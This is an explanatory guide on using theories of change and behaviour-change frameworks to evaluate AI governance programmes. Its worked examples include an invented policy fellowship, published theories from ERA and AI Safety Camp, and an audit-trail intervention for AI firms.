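# Using Theories of Change to Test the Assumptions Behind AI Governance Programmes

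## What a theory of change is and why AI governance needs one

A theory of change is a written account of how and why an activity should lead, step by step, to a stated result. Charities, aid agencies and government departments write one when they plan a programme, and evaluators later use it to work out why the programme succeeded or failed. For example, a fellowship might pay people to spend a few months learning about AI policy because its organisers want AI to be safer. For that to work, people have to apply, learn something useful, find work in government, and then do the work differently from whoever would otherwise have had the job. The theory of change sets out these steps in order, with a reason for expecting each to follow from the one before.

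People who use theories of change have never agreed on a vocabulary. Vogel (2012), in *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*, drew on 40 interviews with staff at 25 organisations and found no single definition or set method. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF, 2022), which funds trials of teaching programmes in English schools, cites a count of 22 phrases that writers sometimes use interchangeably with "logic model", including "theory of change". The most common meanings are below, each with an example from an imagined AI policy fellowship.

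| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | An account of how and why an activity should lead, step by step, to a stated result | Paid training lets people leave other careers for policy posts, where they write better rules, which make AI safer |
| Programme logic (or logic model) | The short form, usually a diagram running from inputs and activities through outputs to outcomes | Stipends → seminars → trained fellows → fellows in policy posts |
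| Input | A resource the programme uses | Money for stipends |
| Activity | What staff do with the resources | A twelve-week seminar on AI regulation |
| Output | The direct product of an activity | Twenty fellows finish the seminar |
| Outcome | A change in what people know, can do or actually do | A fellow takes a job with a legislator and drafts an amendment on AI testing |
| Assumption | A condition that must hold for one step to lead to the next | Legislators' offices want to hire people with this training |
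| Counterfactual | What would have happened without the programme | The same fellow finds the same job unaided, three months later |

Outputs and outcomes are easy to confuse. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation, an American grantmaker, distinguishes them in its *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) for the organisations it funds. "Outputs" are the size and scope of what a programme delivers, such as classes taught, and "outcomes" are changes in the participants. Twenty people finishing a seminar is an output, however good the seminar was. The foundation uses "impact" for changes in organisations, communities or whole systems, which it expects within about seven to ten years.

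Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), a manual for managers of aid projects, illustrates assumptions with a commuter who predicts that catching the eight o'clock bus will get her to the office on time. Her prediction assumes that the bus won't break down and that the traffic will keep moving, neither of which she controls. Once she has written these assumptions down, she can ask the bus company how often its buses break down and, if the answer is 80 per cent of the time, rent a car.

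The counterfactual needs more care because nobody can observe it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluator's audit of 17 training programmes, splits it into two parts for programmes that train people for jobs. A fellow's new job adds to the field only if she would not have got it without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good.

### Where the tool came from

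In the 1960s the American government ran a series of large social programmes, including the Community Action Program of the War on Poverty, and most of them required systematic evaluation, as Carol Weiss recalled in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*. In a 1997 chapter, which Rogers (2007) revisited in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, Weiss traced the idea of a programme's "theory" to this period. In 1967 Edward Suchman distinguished programmes that fail because staff never carry out the planned activities from those that fail because the activities have no effect. Weiss's own 1972 book added a diagram of a programme in which teachers visit pupils at home. The visits might raise reading scores because teachers come to understand the family's culture and teach in terms the child finds comfortable. Or parents might learn what the school expects and help with homework, or a visit might reveal a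 treatable health problem. Weiss urged evaluators to collect data on the links between the visits and the scores, as well as on the scores.

Aid agencies developed a similar approach separately. In 1969 the US Agency for International Development commissioned a consultancy, Practical Concepts Incorporated, to analyse its project evaluations. The consultancy found that objectives were vague and that evaluators fell back on their own ideas of good and bad. It also found that managers justified their projects by the ultimate benefits but would not take responsibility for those benefits, because too much lay outside their control. Its remedy was the logical framework, or logframe, a one-page grid whose rows rise from inputs through outputs and purpose to goal. Each step up is a hypothesis, for example that producing the outputs will achieve the purpose, and one column lists the assumptions. Managers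 were responsible for producing the outputs, but they only had to do what a reasonable person would do to achieve the purpose. The agency tested the logframe in 1970 and used it in 30 country programmes that year and in 1971.

The Kellogg Foundation promoted the logic model among American charities with a handbook in 1998 and the guide of 2004. The model has five boxes, running from resources to impact, which a reader follows from left to right as a series of if-then statements. The phrase "theory of change" probably spread largely through a 1990s initiative at the Aspen Institute, an American non-profit, on how to evaluate complicated community programmes. Vogel, who tells this part of the history, thinks many people adopted the newer term because the logframe had become contract paperwork and they wanted to bring back the analysis that it had once involved.

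### How a theory of change differs from a programme logic

In practice the two often overlap, and the EEF does not strictly distinguish them. The important difference is whether the arrows in the diagram are explained. Rogers complained that many organisations claiming to use programme theory draw about five boxes in a row and join them with unlabelled arrows. Such a diagram omits the mechanism, which is whatever in people's response to the programme produces the result. Weiss gave the example of a contraceptive counselling service. Counselling is the activity, but if pregnancies fall, the mechanism could be what women learned from it, the confidence they gained, or a taboo that weakened once the service existed.

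A policy fellowship has the same ambiguity. It may work by teaching fellows, introducing them to people who hire, giving them a credential, or paying their rent while they look for a job. The boxes and arrows in the diagram look the same in each case. An organiser who thinks the teaching matters most will spend the money on lecturers, but if the fellowship works mainly through the credential, a shorter and cheaper course might do as well.

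Vogel's interviewees also generally distinguished theories of change from logic models by scope. They saw a theory of change as a map of how change happens in a given setting, including several possible routes and the part other people play, and a logic model as a map of one intervention within that process.

The extra writing is useful when a programme disappoints. The World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* recommends a theory detailed enough to distinguish implementation failure from theory failure, a distinction Suchman drew earlier. For example, if half the fellows on a course drop out, the organisers have an implementation problem. But if they all finish and no office will hire them, the theory was wrong, and running the course more efficiently will not help. The World Bank also warns that theories of change often contain parts nobody can test, and that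 their writers tend to leave out rival explanations.

### A final result that nobody can observe in time

AI governance covers how people make decisions about AI and the institutions that help them decide well. Many of those who fund and run programmes in the field do so to lower the chance of a catastrophe, including human extinction. That goal is unusually awkward as the final outcome in a theory of change.

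A malaria charity can compare deaths in places with and without bed nets, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a programme prevented. If a programme cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9, that would be an enormous achievement, yet in 99 cases out of 100 the outcome would be the same with or without it, and evaluators can observe only one case. Waiting doesn't help either. The Kellogg Foundation's seven to ten years is a long time in a field where some programme staff expect AI to match human abilities within a few years, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late for the people who hoped to prevent it.

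In the discussion beneath Thomas-Walters's audit, one commenter called the reduction of existential risk "unobservable directly in the near-term" and added that near-term stand-ins for it might be badly misleading. The worry is fair because, as another comment points out, people in the field still disagree about whether RLHF, a way of training models on human ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety. They would therefore also disagree about whether a fellow who goes on to work on it counts as a success or a harm.

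So programmes report what they can count. The *Alumni outcomes* page of ERA, an AI research fellowship, opens with an output in the strict sense, the number of fellows supported (over 200), followed by testimonials. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, advertises that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role and no statement of how many graduates the figure covers. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, is franker than most about its survey of 123 alumni from 2025. It describes the answers as the most downstream evidence it has, warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats alumni's accounts of how the programme affected them as opinion.

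Funders rely on similar evidence. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), bases its case for such grants on first-principles arguments, survey work and many conversations with people now in the field. This is some evidence, and a job in the field is closer to the goal than a place on a course, but it falls well short of showing that anyone made a decision differently. The aid consultants found a similar problem in 1969, when managers justified projects by a distant benefit but measured something else.

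### Putting people's actions into the theory

In 2022 Alexander Saeri, a behaviour-science researcher, proposed focusing on the observable part of the causal chain. He argued that if governance is about decisions, it must have its effects through the actions that follow from them. Such actions include a legislator introducing a bill to stop companies selling AI hardware to buyers in another country, a graduate applying for a job at an AI company, and an engineering team documenting how it built a model. A fellowship or law that changes no actions of this kind has done nothing for safety.

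The claim that behaviour always comes between a programme and its result is close to a truism, since even a purely technical safeguard needs someone to install it and someone else not to switch it off. Saeri's own wording was a little weaker, saying that behaviour "typically" comes between them. The argument is more useful as a way to make a written plan checkable. "Fund a fellowship, get better AI policy" contains nothing that anyone could check. Asking who needs to do what differently turns it into claims about particular people: fellows apply for policy posts, offices hire them, and the people they work for take their advice. Each claim rests on an assumption that someone can look into this year, by reading job advertisements or by asking the people who do the hiring.

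Saeri's other reason was that organisations are bad at guessing what will change people's behaviour. In his experience with government departments and large organisations, most do what they usually do, such as teaching or punishing people, without finding out what influences the behaviour they want. When it fails, they often say the reason was obvious. Rogers gives an example of the same habit from public health, where programmes kept assuming that better knowledge changes attitudes and therefore behaviour, a theory she calls discredited. A course on AI risk can easily rest on the same theory.

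Saeri offered modest evidence, consisting of professional experience and a hypothetical case about audit trails, the records that let outsiders check how a firm developed its AI. Saeri did not offer a trial in which programmes with a behavioural theory did better than programmes without one. Observation can establish whether engineers keep the records, but people will still have to rely on argument to decide whether the records make a catastrophe less likely. If the engineers don't keep them, though, it is clear that the programme has failed, even with that harder question unresolved.

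### Fellowships, campaigns and rules

Three kinds of programme come up again and again in AI governance, and the people whose actions matter are different in each.

A fellowship trains or pays people so that they take up work on AI safety or policy. Its success depends on what the fellows do, but also on whether employers hire them and whether their colleagues and superiors later listen to them. Most of what fellowships publish is about the fellows.

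A policy campaign tries to get a legislature, minister or regulator to adopt, change or drop a measure. Campaigners can easily count meetings and press articles. The decision may belong to a handful of officials. Saeri's approach suits this situation less well, because he says behaviour science works best on populations of at least tens or hundreds and a small group of actors may call for other methods.

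Rules and standards tell AI firms what to do, for instance to test a model before release or to report serious incidents. Adopting them makes AI systems safer only if people inside the firms comply, and some of those people will have release dates to meet. The three kinds of programme also feed into one another. For example, a former fellow drafts the clause that a campaign has been asking for, the legislature passes it, and a team of engineers then decides how carefully to follow it.

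## Writing the chain as actions by named people

### Working back from the result

Most plans begin with the activity. Someone wants to run a fellowship and reasons that it will teach people about AI so that they find policy jobs, so that policy improves. Each step sounds plausible, and nobody questions whether to run the fellowship. The usual advice is to start with the goal. The Wallace Foundation's *Theory of Change Tool for Strategic Planning* (2023) describes the version that the Aspen Institute teaches, in which planners name the long-term goal, list the preconditions that are necessary and sufficient for it, and work backwards in the same way to the earliest changes.

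Suppose the goal is that no AI company releases a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people. For that, companies have to test their models for this ability and hold back the ones that fail. A law may first have to require the tests. A legislator has to propose the law, and she is more likely to do so if someone gives her a workable draft. That could be an adviser on her staff, who first had to apply for the job and, before that, learn enough about AI to be worth hiring. A fellowship comes up only at this point, when it's already obvious that the legislator could get a draft in other ways, such as from a law professor paid to write one.

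Aspen's "necessary and sufficient" standard is too strict for a chain like this, because people can learn AI policy without a fellowship, and learning it doesn't guarantee them a job. It is more realistic to ask what would have to happen on this route and to note the other routes.

Working backwards can still produce a vague plan. The Center for Theory of Change's *Backwards Mapping and Connecting Outcomes* describes Project Superwomen, which aimed to get survivors of domestic violence into long-term jobs at a livable wage. Its planners worked back to three preconditions: coping skills, marketable skills and appropriate behaviour at work. All three are sensible, but the first two are attributes of the women rather than actions by anyone, and none of them mentions an employer.

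### Asking who needs to do what differently

The remedy is to ask, at each step, who needs to do what differently, by when and how often. Saeri brought the question into AI governance from health research. *Developing theory-informed behaviour change interventions to implement evidence into practice* (French, Green and colleagues, 2012) made it the first step in a method for getting doctors to follow medical evidence. The researchers turned an Australian guideline on acute back pain into two target behaviours for GPs: ordering an X-ray only if they suspected a fracture, and advising patients to stay active. They could check the first in patients' files and the second by asking the patients.

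A step can easily seem specific when it isn't. In *Action, actor, context, target, time (AACTT)*, Presseau, McCleary and colleagues (2019) discuss the instruction to record a blood pressure reading for people with diabetes, which doesn't establish whether the doctor, the nurse or the administrator should do it, or at which appointment. Their framework specifies an action by the five things in its title, where "target" means the person for whom or with whom someone acts. They cite a review of 67 reports on behaviour-change programmes, of which only five gave the action, target, context and time, the four items on an older checklist that left out the actor. The time seems especially easy to forget. In *Specifying behavioural and strategy components of de-implementation efforts targeting low-value prescribing practices*, a review of 11 studies, every study gave the action, but five omitted the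 time or left it unclear.

The framework also shows how one person's action depends on what others do first. For nurses to clean their hands, hospital leaders have to set a policy, managers have to buy dispensers and maintenance staff have to refill them. A campaign aimed only at the nurses would fail in a hospital with empty dispensers.

"Raise awareness" and "build capacity" are the phrases that most often need replacing. *Behavioural prioritisation* (Slattery and Kneebone, 2021) defines a behaviour as an "observable action" at a particular time and place, as opposed to what someone thinks or feels. A practical test is whether someone who knew nothing of the plan could see the step happen. "Raise legislators' awareness of AI risk" fails, but "members of the science committee question an AI company about its safety tests at a public hearing before the summer recess" passes.

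*Outcome Mapping* (Earl, Carden and Smutylo, 2001), a planning manual from a Canadian development agency, illustrates capacity building with a project that installs water filters. Evaluators would traditionally count the filters and test the water before and after. Under the manual's approach, they would also check whether local people test for contaminants, change the filters and call in experts when needed, because the water won't stay clean otherwise. "Build the regulator's capacity to oversee AI" could likewise become "the regulator's staff run their own tests on each major new model within a month of its release".

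### One fellowship written out

The invented fellowship below takes twenty people a year for a twelve-week seminar on AI regulation.

| Step | Vague version | Who does what, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | Raise awareness of careers in AI policy | People with at least three years' experience in law, engineering or government send in an application by 31 January |
| Complete | Build fellows' capacity | Fellows attend the seminar every week from March to May and hand in a policy memo at the end |
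| Apply for a post | Strengthen the talent pipeline | Each fellow applies for at least two AI governance or safety posts a month from June until they find one, or until December |
| Be hired | Bring new people into the field | A hiring manager in a legislator's office, a ministry or a safety organisation offers the fellow a post by December, and the fellow accepts |
| Do work that a decision-maker uses | Inform policy | In the first year of the job the former fellow writes a briefing or draft clause every three months, and a legislator or senior official uses at least one in a meeting or a speech |
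| The decision-maker acts on it | Better decisions about AI | Within two years of the hiring, that legislator or official does something the work recommended, such as proposing a law that requires safety tests before release |

A fellowship could report success on everything in the middle column without anyone finding a job. In the right-hand column, the actor changes from applicants to fellows, then to a hiring manager, and finally to someone who may never have heard of the fellowship. Plans tend to leave out the hiring manager, because "fellows find jobs" sounds like something fellows do by themselves.

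The last two steps are separate because an official can quote a briefing in a speech and then not act on it. The last step also depends on the organisers writing down beforehand which actions they would welcome, because otherwise any decision a former fellow was involved in will look like a good one. The dates are arbitrary, but without them the organisers could always say that the fellows need more time. The chain still lacks a probability for each step, which the organisers would add before the first fellows arrive.

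### Listing the candidates

Few programmes can work on every behaviour in their chain, so it helps to choose from a list that includes the actions of less obvious people. The Department for Transport's *A behavioural science and systems thinking approach* (2025) provides such a list for one British ministry, covering what its staff would have to do for the ministry to use AI safely and well.

Two of the department's social researchers drew a first map and showed it to two senior colleagues who worked on AI governance. They then held six online workshops for staff from nine groups, including data scientists, procurement staff and ordinary users. Participants wrote down what they expected their own group to be doing once the department had adopted AI successfully, and what might hinder the harder behaviours. The researchers merged the answers into 48 behaviours, joined them with arrows and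 sorted them into six areas, such as data management and governance. Staff from each group checked the result. Lawyers joined late as a tenth group, and senior AI experts advised on what the lawyers should be doing.

Only three of the 48 behaviours fall under "use", which covers staff using AI in their everyday work. Most of the others have to happen in the background. For example, procurement staff have to tell the oversight group when a product they are buying contains AI. A programme that only trained users would miss these background behaviours.

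The map is weaker as a set of target behaviours. A stranger could observe "Obtain permissions and sign-offs", but "manage risks" mostly restates the hoped-for result, since its description begins with ensuring that people use AI safely and effectively. "Use AI safely, responsibly and effectively" combines seven different actions, from choosing a suitable tool to disclosing that AI helped to write something. The map also records what staff thought they ought to do, and nobody checked how many were doing it. The Department for Transport expects that some relevant behaviours are missing.

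The case study is more precise because it traces one behaviour, procuring AI training for staff, to one person, the department's learning and capability lead. The lead had little time and knew too little about AI to compare courses, and the colleagues who could have advised were often busy. The department paid for consultants, set aside money for a training provider and shortened the approval process. The study doesn't report whether staff then got their training.

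### Choosing which behaviours to work on

The Department for Transport suggests four criteria, adapted from a standard guide to behaviour change: how much difference the change would make, how easy it would be to bring about, how it would affect other behaviours, and how easy it would be to measure. Kneebone, Smith and Fielding (2017), in *The Impact-Likelihood Matrix*, proposed a simpler tool for policymakers that uses only the first two. In one version, described in BehaviourWorks Australia's *Five steps to select the right behaviour to target*, raters score each behaviour out of five for its impact and for how likely people are to adopt it, then plot the scores on a grid. Another scoring sheet, *BCW worksheets*, excludes a behaviour rated "unacceptable" on one criterion, however well it scores on the rest.

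Here is how four candidates might compare for the invented fellowship. The ratings are guesses, as they usually would be at this stage.

| Candidate behaviour | Likely effect on safety | Organisers' influence over it | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people apply to the fellowship | Low, if good applicants already outnumber places | High | High |
| Fellows apply for more policy posts | Medium | High | High |
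| Hiring managers interview people who have never worked in government | High, if this is what keeps fellows out | Medium | Medium |
| Legislators propose laws on AI testing | High | Low | High |

The fellowship's organisers would probably find it most natural to work on the first two, because they can act on them directly and count the results. The third may matter more, and the organisers could find out by asking a dozen hiring managers why they rejected former fellows.

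Ease of measurement should probably only break ties. If it counts as much as the other criteria, the programme will drift towards whatever is easy to count, which for a fellowship is applications. The effect on safety deserves the most weight but is the hardest to rate. Usually raters can only ask whether the chain would still work if the behaviour didn't change.

Slattery and Kneebone argue that choosing the target behaviour well can double a project's effect or more, and that projects with a single target behaviour are more likely to succeed because each extra one adds cost and complexity. This advice only partly fits a fellowship, because all six of its steps have to happen. The organisers can focus their effort on one step, but they still have to monitor the other five.

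*Achieving behaviour change* (West, Michie and colleagues, 2020), a guide for the British government, lists common mistakes in choosing target behaviours. One is to choose an outcome, such as weight loss, instead of a behaviour, such as eating less. "Become a leader in AI policy" is also an outcome rather than a behaviour. Another mistake is to consider only the people whose behaviour the programme is ultimately meant to change, and not the people around them. A programme to cut the calories that children eat may work better if it targets whoever packs their lunches.

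### Two published theories

In 2023 ERA, which then covered existential risks in general, published the theory of change for its eight-week fellowship in Cambridge. The four objectives were for fellows to understand existential risk better, gain research skills, find out whether the work suits them and make connections with other researchers. ERA listed eight assumptions and rated its confidence in each. It was highly confident that fellows are receptive to learning, partly because at least 81 per cent had named learning as a top priority in a survey. It had low confidence that fellows would stay in the field, mostly because it lacked evidence. The organisers estimated, from personal contact and what they called rough googling, that about 80 per cent of earlier fellows were still doing relevant work. ERA also listed open questions and five conditions that would count as failure, such as fellows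 producing little research.

*Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* is shorter and more personal. One of the organisers wrote it around January 2025, after a fundraising discussion showed that the camp had never made its theory clear. AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme in which teams work on a project for about three months. The organiser ranks its benefits by importance: learning by doing, then networking and forming new teams, then the projects' results, then letting people test whether the work suits them. A final "miscellaneous" heading covers how the organisers treat applicants.

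Set against the six steps of the invented fellowship, the two have the same gap.

| Step | ERA | *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | Observable: more than 600 people applied in one round | Observable: project leaders publish plans, people apply to join, and leaders chose 192 of 420 applicants for the tenth camp |
| Complete | Observable: fellows propose a topic, write a plan with a research manager and present their work | Observable: each team delivers the output named in its plan |
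| Apply for a post | Missing: fellows "pursue careers" | Missing |
| Be hired | Missing: the job market appears only as an outside factor | Missing, apart from one former participant who became a full-time researcher |
| Do work that a decision-maker uses | Missing, though one assumption is that policymakers will engage with fellows | Missing from the general account, though each project has its own theory of change |
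| The decision-maker acts on it | Missing: the theory explicitly sets aside whether more and better research reduces risk | Missing |

Neither programme promises policy jobs, so it would be unfair to expect these exact steps. The chain for a research fellowship could end with a safety team at an AI company using a fellow's method. But it does need to end with someone outside the programme acting, and in both theories almost all the named actors are inside it.

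ERA's theory is still much better than most. A consultant who had worked on more than twenty theories of change put it in the top tenth, and suggested adding outcomes for mentors, staff and the university. In *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan similarly list what PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, offers fellows, mentors and the field. But these are benefits, and a chain needs to include what each group will do.

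The camp organiser's account covers assumptions in less detail but connects the theory to decisions better. At the early camps, the organisers accepted people first and let them form teams around ideas they had brainstormed. Some teams agreed only superficially on what they wanted to do. Now a project leader writes the plan first and then picks the team. The organiser's reasoning is about what particular people do at a particular point, which makes it possible to see that the old arrangement was failing.

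### How long the chain should be

The Center for Theory of Change finds three or four levels reasonable in many cases. Leaving things out is the more common fault. The EA Forum's *Theory of change*, a reference page for people in effective altruism, warns against large leaps between steps and against merging two outcomes into one, as in "government introduces and enforces regulation". Legislators introduce a rule and inspectors enforce it, and a country can easily have a rule that isn't enforced.

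Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, describes a research group that plans to review the literature, find useful insights and publish them. The group could do all of this perfectly and be widely cited without changing anything. A charity from Charity Entrepreneurship's programme wrote a better version, which extends the chain to new projects, hires and money moved. That version still omits the steps in which other organisations understand the research, value it and use it to change what they do.

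Understanding and valuing happen in people's heads, so the writer needs visible signs of them. Earl and colleagues use "progress markers" for this. ILAC, an initiative on learning in agricultural research, defines these as graduated indicators of changed behaviour. For a fellow's briefing, the markers might be that the official replies, then invites the fellow to explain it, then asks for a draft clause.

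A workable rule is to start a new step whenever a different person has to act, or when the same person could do the first thing without doing the second. Splitting a step makes the weak point easier to find. It may make the plan look less likely to work, but it doesn't make it so. Presseau and colleagues limit the detail to what is measurable, useful and practical. Charity Entrepreneurship left its operations staff out of its diagram because their work was too obvious to need stating, but warned that people generally leave out too much.

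### Parallel routes and harmful side effects

Most programmes work in more than one way, so a single line of steps rarely suits them. A fellow from the invented programme might join a legislator's office, publish a memo that an official reads without hiring the author, or persuade a former colleague to apply the next year. Each route needs its own line with its own actors, and the lines should join only where the steps are the same. Davies, in *Representing Theories Of Change*, considers the connections between events a widespread weakness of these diagrams. One common ambiguity is two arrows running into the same box, which could mean that either is enough or that both are necessary. Writing "or" or "and" beside the arrows shows which is meant.

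Ranking the routes, as the camp's organiser does, is useful because they compete. Moving the camp online weakened networking between teams, which would have been a serious loss if networking had been ranked first. The organiser expects the projects' results to matter less than what people learn, because the projects get only three months of part-time work. A table of who does what loses less context than a flowchart. The organiser drew a flowchart only for readers who like them, and thinks they cut out too much context to help with thinking.

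Parallel routes can also make a programme impossible to fault. ERA admits to this difficulty. If the organisers count both fellows who stay in the field and fellows who leave for other valuable work as successes, they may be "rationalising all positive outcomes". The second route needs an observable endpoint too. For example, a fellow who had planned to do a doctorate in AI safety decides against it within six months and takes a named alternative. A fellow who drifts away would then not count as a success under either route.

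Harmful side effects belong in the chain for the same reason and in the same form. West and colleagues give the example of a school that restricts the food it offers, whose pupils then buy more sweets on the way home. ERA includes the risk that it gives fellows such a bad impression of existential risk research that they avoid the field, and rates this risk as moderate. In the invented fellowship, a safety organisation might lose its best analyst to the seminar for twelve weeks, or a fellow might use the training to get a job making AI models more capable. Each of these harms can go on the diagram as a branch from the step where it starts, with an actor and a date.

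A chain can easily leave out the people a programme turns away. AI Safety Camp rejected 228 applicants for its tenth round, some of whom might reasonably have concluded that the field didn't want them. Its organisers gave personal feedback to everyone who had applied to lead a project, and emailed the other rejected applicants. They also offered to introduce applicants to others who lived nearby.

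## Finding the assumptions beneath each step

In the invented fellowship's chain, a hiring manager offers a fellow a post by December. An outsider could check whether this happens, but the chain gives no reason to expect it. To make the offer, the manager needs a vacancy, some way of judging a candidate who has never worked in government, and a reason to prefer that candidate to the usual ones. The organisers are assuming all three, perhaps without having thought about them. A checklist of what any behaviour requires makes such assumptions easier to find.

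### Capability, opportunity and motivation

The checklist Saeri used comes from COM-B. In *The behaviour change wheel* (2011), Michie, van Stralen and West proposed that a behaviour (B) happens only when someone has the capability (C), opportunity (O) and motivation (M) for it. They drew on a 1991 meeting of American behavioural theorists and on the criminal law principle that a prosecutor must show means, opportunity and motive. They divided each condition in two.

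| Component | What it covers | What the hiring manager needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capability | Bodily strength and skill | Very little, since this is office work |
| Psychological capability | Knowledge and the ability to reason | She can tell whether an engineer or lawyer would make a good policy adviser |
| Physical opportunity | What the surroundings allow, including time and money | The office has a vacancy and the budget to fill it by December |
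| Social opportunity | What the people around her treat as normal | Her colleagues are used to hiring from outside government |
| Reflective motivation | Judgements and plans | She concludes that an AI specialist would be more useful than another generalist |
| Automatic motivation | Emotions, impulses and habits | She doesn't simply go back to the kind of person she always hires |

The fellowship's seminar changes the fellows but supplies almost nothing in the right-hand column, so the manager's side of the step has to be in place already.

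All three conditions have to be present because more of one can't make up for the lack of another. If the office has no vacancy, teaching the fellows more won't produce an offer. Michie and colleagues make an exception for reflective motivation, since people often act out of habit without deliberating. The conditions also affect one another, and the behaviour affects them in turn. An office that hires one fellow and likes the result will more readily consider hiring a second.

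This is nearly true by definition. If someone who seems able, free and willing still doesn't act, an analyst can always conclude that one of the conditions was missing after all. COM-B therefore can't predict whether the manager will make an offer, but it is a good list of places to look for reasons she might not. The 2011 paper tested only whether people could apply its categories consistently. Two of its authors separately sorted the 24 parts of an English tobacco-control strategy by type of intervention and agreed on 88 per cent of them. They left it to later research to test whether the model leads to better programmes.

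One of their examples shows how a survey can miss a cause that affects everyone. A study found that GPs who worried about harming their relationship with patients differed from other GPs in how often they advised smokers to quit. GPs in general are also short of time and get little reward for giving the advice. Because these constraints affect all GPs equally, they can't explain why some give the advice more often than others, and the comparison misses them. Reassuring the worried doctors, the obvious response to the study, wouldn't address them. Likewise, an organiser who compares fellows who found policy jobs with fellows who didn't could learn a lot about the fellows and miss a general shortage of vacancies.

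### The assumptions on each arrow

COM-B covers one behaviour at a time. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, built it into a complete theory of change. Thorpe's *Understanding Behaviour Change in Theory-Based Evaluation of Market Systems Development Programmes* adapts Mayne's theory for aid programmes that work with businesses. Mayne replaced general labels such as "immediate outcome" with descriptions of what happens to people. A programme's outputs reach people, who react to them. Their capacity to act changes, then their behaviour, which produces a direct benefit and eventually improves wellbeing. Each link between these stages has its own class of assumptions, shown here for the invented fellowship.

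| Arrow | What it assumes in general | What it assumes for the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs → reach and reaction | The intended people encounter the programme and take it seriously | Experienced lawyers, engineers and officials hear about the fellowship and can afford twelve weeks on its stipend |
| Reach and reaction → capacity change | The programme adds to what they can do, are free to do or want to do | The seminar teaches things that fellows don't already know and that policy offices need |
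| Capacity change → behaviour change | Capability, opportunity and motivation are all present when the time comes to act | Suitable posts are open from June, and fellows are willing to take a pay cut |
| Behaviour change → direct benefit | The new behaviour has the intended effect | Offices hire the fellows who apply, and legislators act on their advice |
| Direct benefit → wellbeing | The benefit is large and lasting enough, and nothing cancels it out | Laws on testing lead companies to hold back dangerous models, and the companies don't move the work abroad |

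The fourth row leaves out most of the chain, because hiring managers and legislators also have to change their behaviour. Thorpe recommends applying the framework separately to each group a programme targets. Hiring managers would have their own chain, beginning with whether they have heard of the fellowship. Doing this for every group would be tedious, so it makes sense to start with the one the organisers know least about.

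Mayne's last two levels fit AI governance less well than they fit aid. A farmer who plants better seed gets the bigger harvest herself, which gives her a reason to plant it again. An engineer who spends an afternoon recording how she trained a model mainly loses time for other work, and any benefit goes to strangers. Without a personal benefit, people may stop a behaviour that started well, so the theory needs to include whatever would keep them doing it, such as a manager who checks the records.

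### What a training programme takes for granted

Mayne's model implies that organisers of fellowships and courses who provide only training are assuming, often without saying so, that participants already have the opportunity and motivation to use what they learn. Suppose a course teaches legislators' staff to read AI companies' safety reports, and everyone does very well on the final test. Back at work, the staff have no time to read the reports, and the legislators they work for are busy with housing. The test scores would not show the organisers that these conditions were keeping staff from using the training.

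To find these assumptions, the writer can mark capability, opportunity and motivation at each step as supplied by the programme, known to exist already, or merely hoped for. In many training programmes, opportunity will be in the last group.

Programmes that do much more than training can make the same mistake. Oxfam's GRAISEA programme tried to get agribusinesses in South-East Asia to adopt policies that support women and small producers. Thorpe recounts that part of the plan relied on multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and other groups agree on shared guidelines. Oxfam assumed that large companies were highly engaged in these initiatives and would probably refer to the guidelines in their business strategies. The evaluation found little evidence of either. Reading a few companies' strategies beforehand might have been enough to raise doubts.

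Another part of the programme went better. In Vietnam, 31 seafood companies adopted gender guidelines and reporting, and 13 of them reported full compliance. Oxfam had supplied practical tools, but the evaluation also credited a powerful government and the standards imposed by export markets. The same tools might have achieved much less in a country without those pressures. A plan to spread voluntary AI safety guidelines through an industry forum relies on similar conditions.

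### Getting AI firms to keep an audit trail

Saeri works through the whole method with an audit-trail example. He imagines a respected non-profit with little money that wants outsiders to be able to verify how mid-size AI firms build their models. The actors are the firms' machine-learning teams, and the target behaviour is documenting their development process so that an outside auditor could check it later. The description of this behaviour still needs to say when it should happen, for example "before each release".

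The non-profit would then interview the teams, survey them or watch them work to find out what helps or hinders them. Saeri made up the findings to demonstrate this stage. Most of them are below, with interventions from his longer list that seem to fit.

| Imagined finding | Condition | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know that other industries keep audit trails but have never kept one | Capability | Training sessions on setting up a documentation system |
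| Detailed records about customers' data could breach privacy rules | Opportunity | Case studies of firms that keep audit trails and still comply |
| Release cycles are too chaotic for anyone to maintain records | Opportunity | Dedicated staff time, or a rule that work can't begin until the firm's leaders have signed off the documentation |
| Some firms feel over-regulated for the risk they pose | Motivation | Information on the benefits of audit trails, or endorsements from leading firms |

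The privacy finding shows why the diagnosis has to come first. If the firms are wrong about the law, case studies might reassure them. If they are right, the problem is a real lack of opportunity, and persuasion would only encourage them to break the rules. A privacy lawyer could probably tell the non-profit whether the firms are right.

Saeri's list has nine types of intervention, including fines and prizes, and he narrowed it by asking what the non-profit could do and what would address the cause. The non-profit has no power to fine anyone. It could easily extend a prize for the best audit trail to more firms, but firms that don't expect to win might ignore it. Helping to develop documentation software might do little for teams without good documentation habits. The last stage, which Saeri described but didn't run, is a pilot to test whether the chosen intervention is feasible, works and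 could reach more firms.

### What real documentation teams struggled with

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil-society groups, has run similar pilots. Its ABOUT ML project recommends ways to document machine-learning systems. Partnership on AI's *Improving Documentation in Practice* describes the first pilot, with an Irish start-up whose product collects drug-safety information from medical journals. Staff took part in workshops, kept a weekly diary and answered a survey three times.

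The start-up had already written an extensive set of documents, following ABOUT ML's guides closely. But staff still didn't know why they were documenting particular things or who would read them. A course on how to write documentation would not have addressed this. The firm's chief technology officer later said that the documents were becoming more targeted and relevant, though this is a participant's own judgement.

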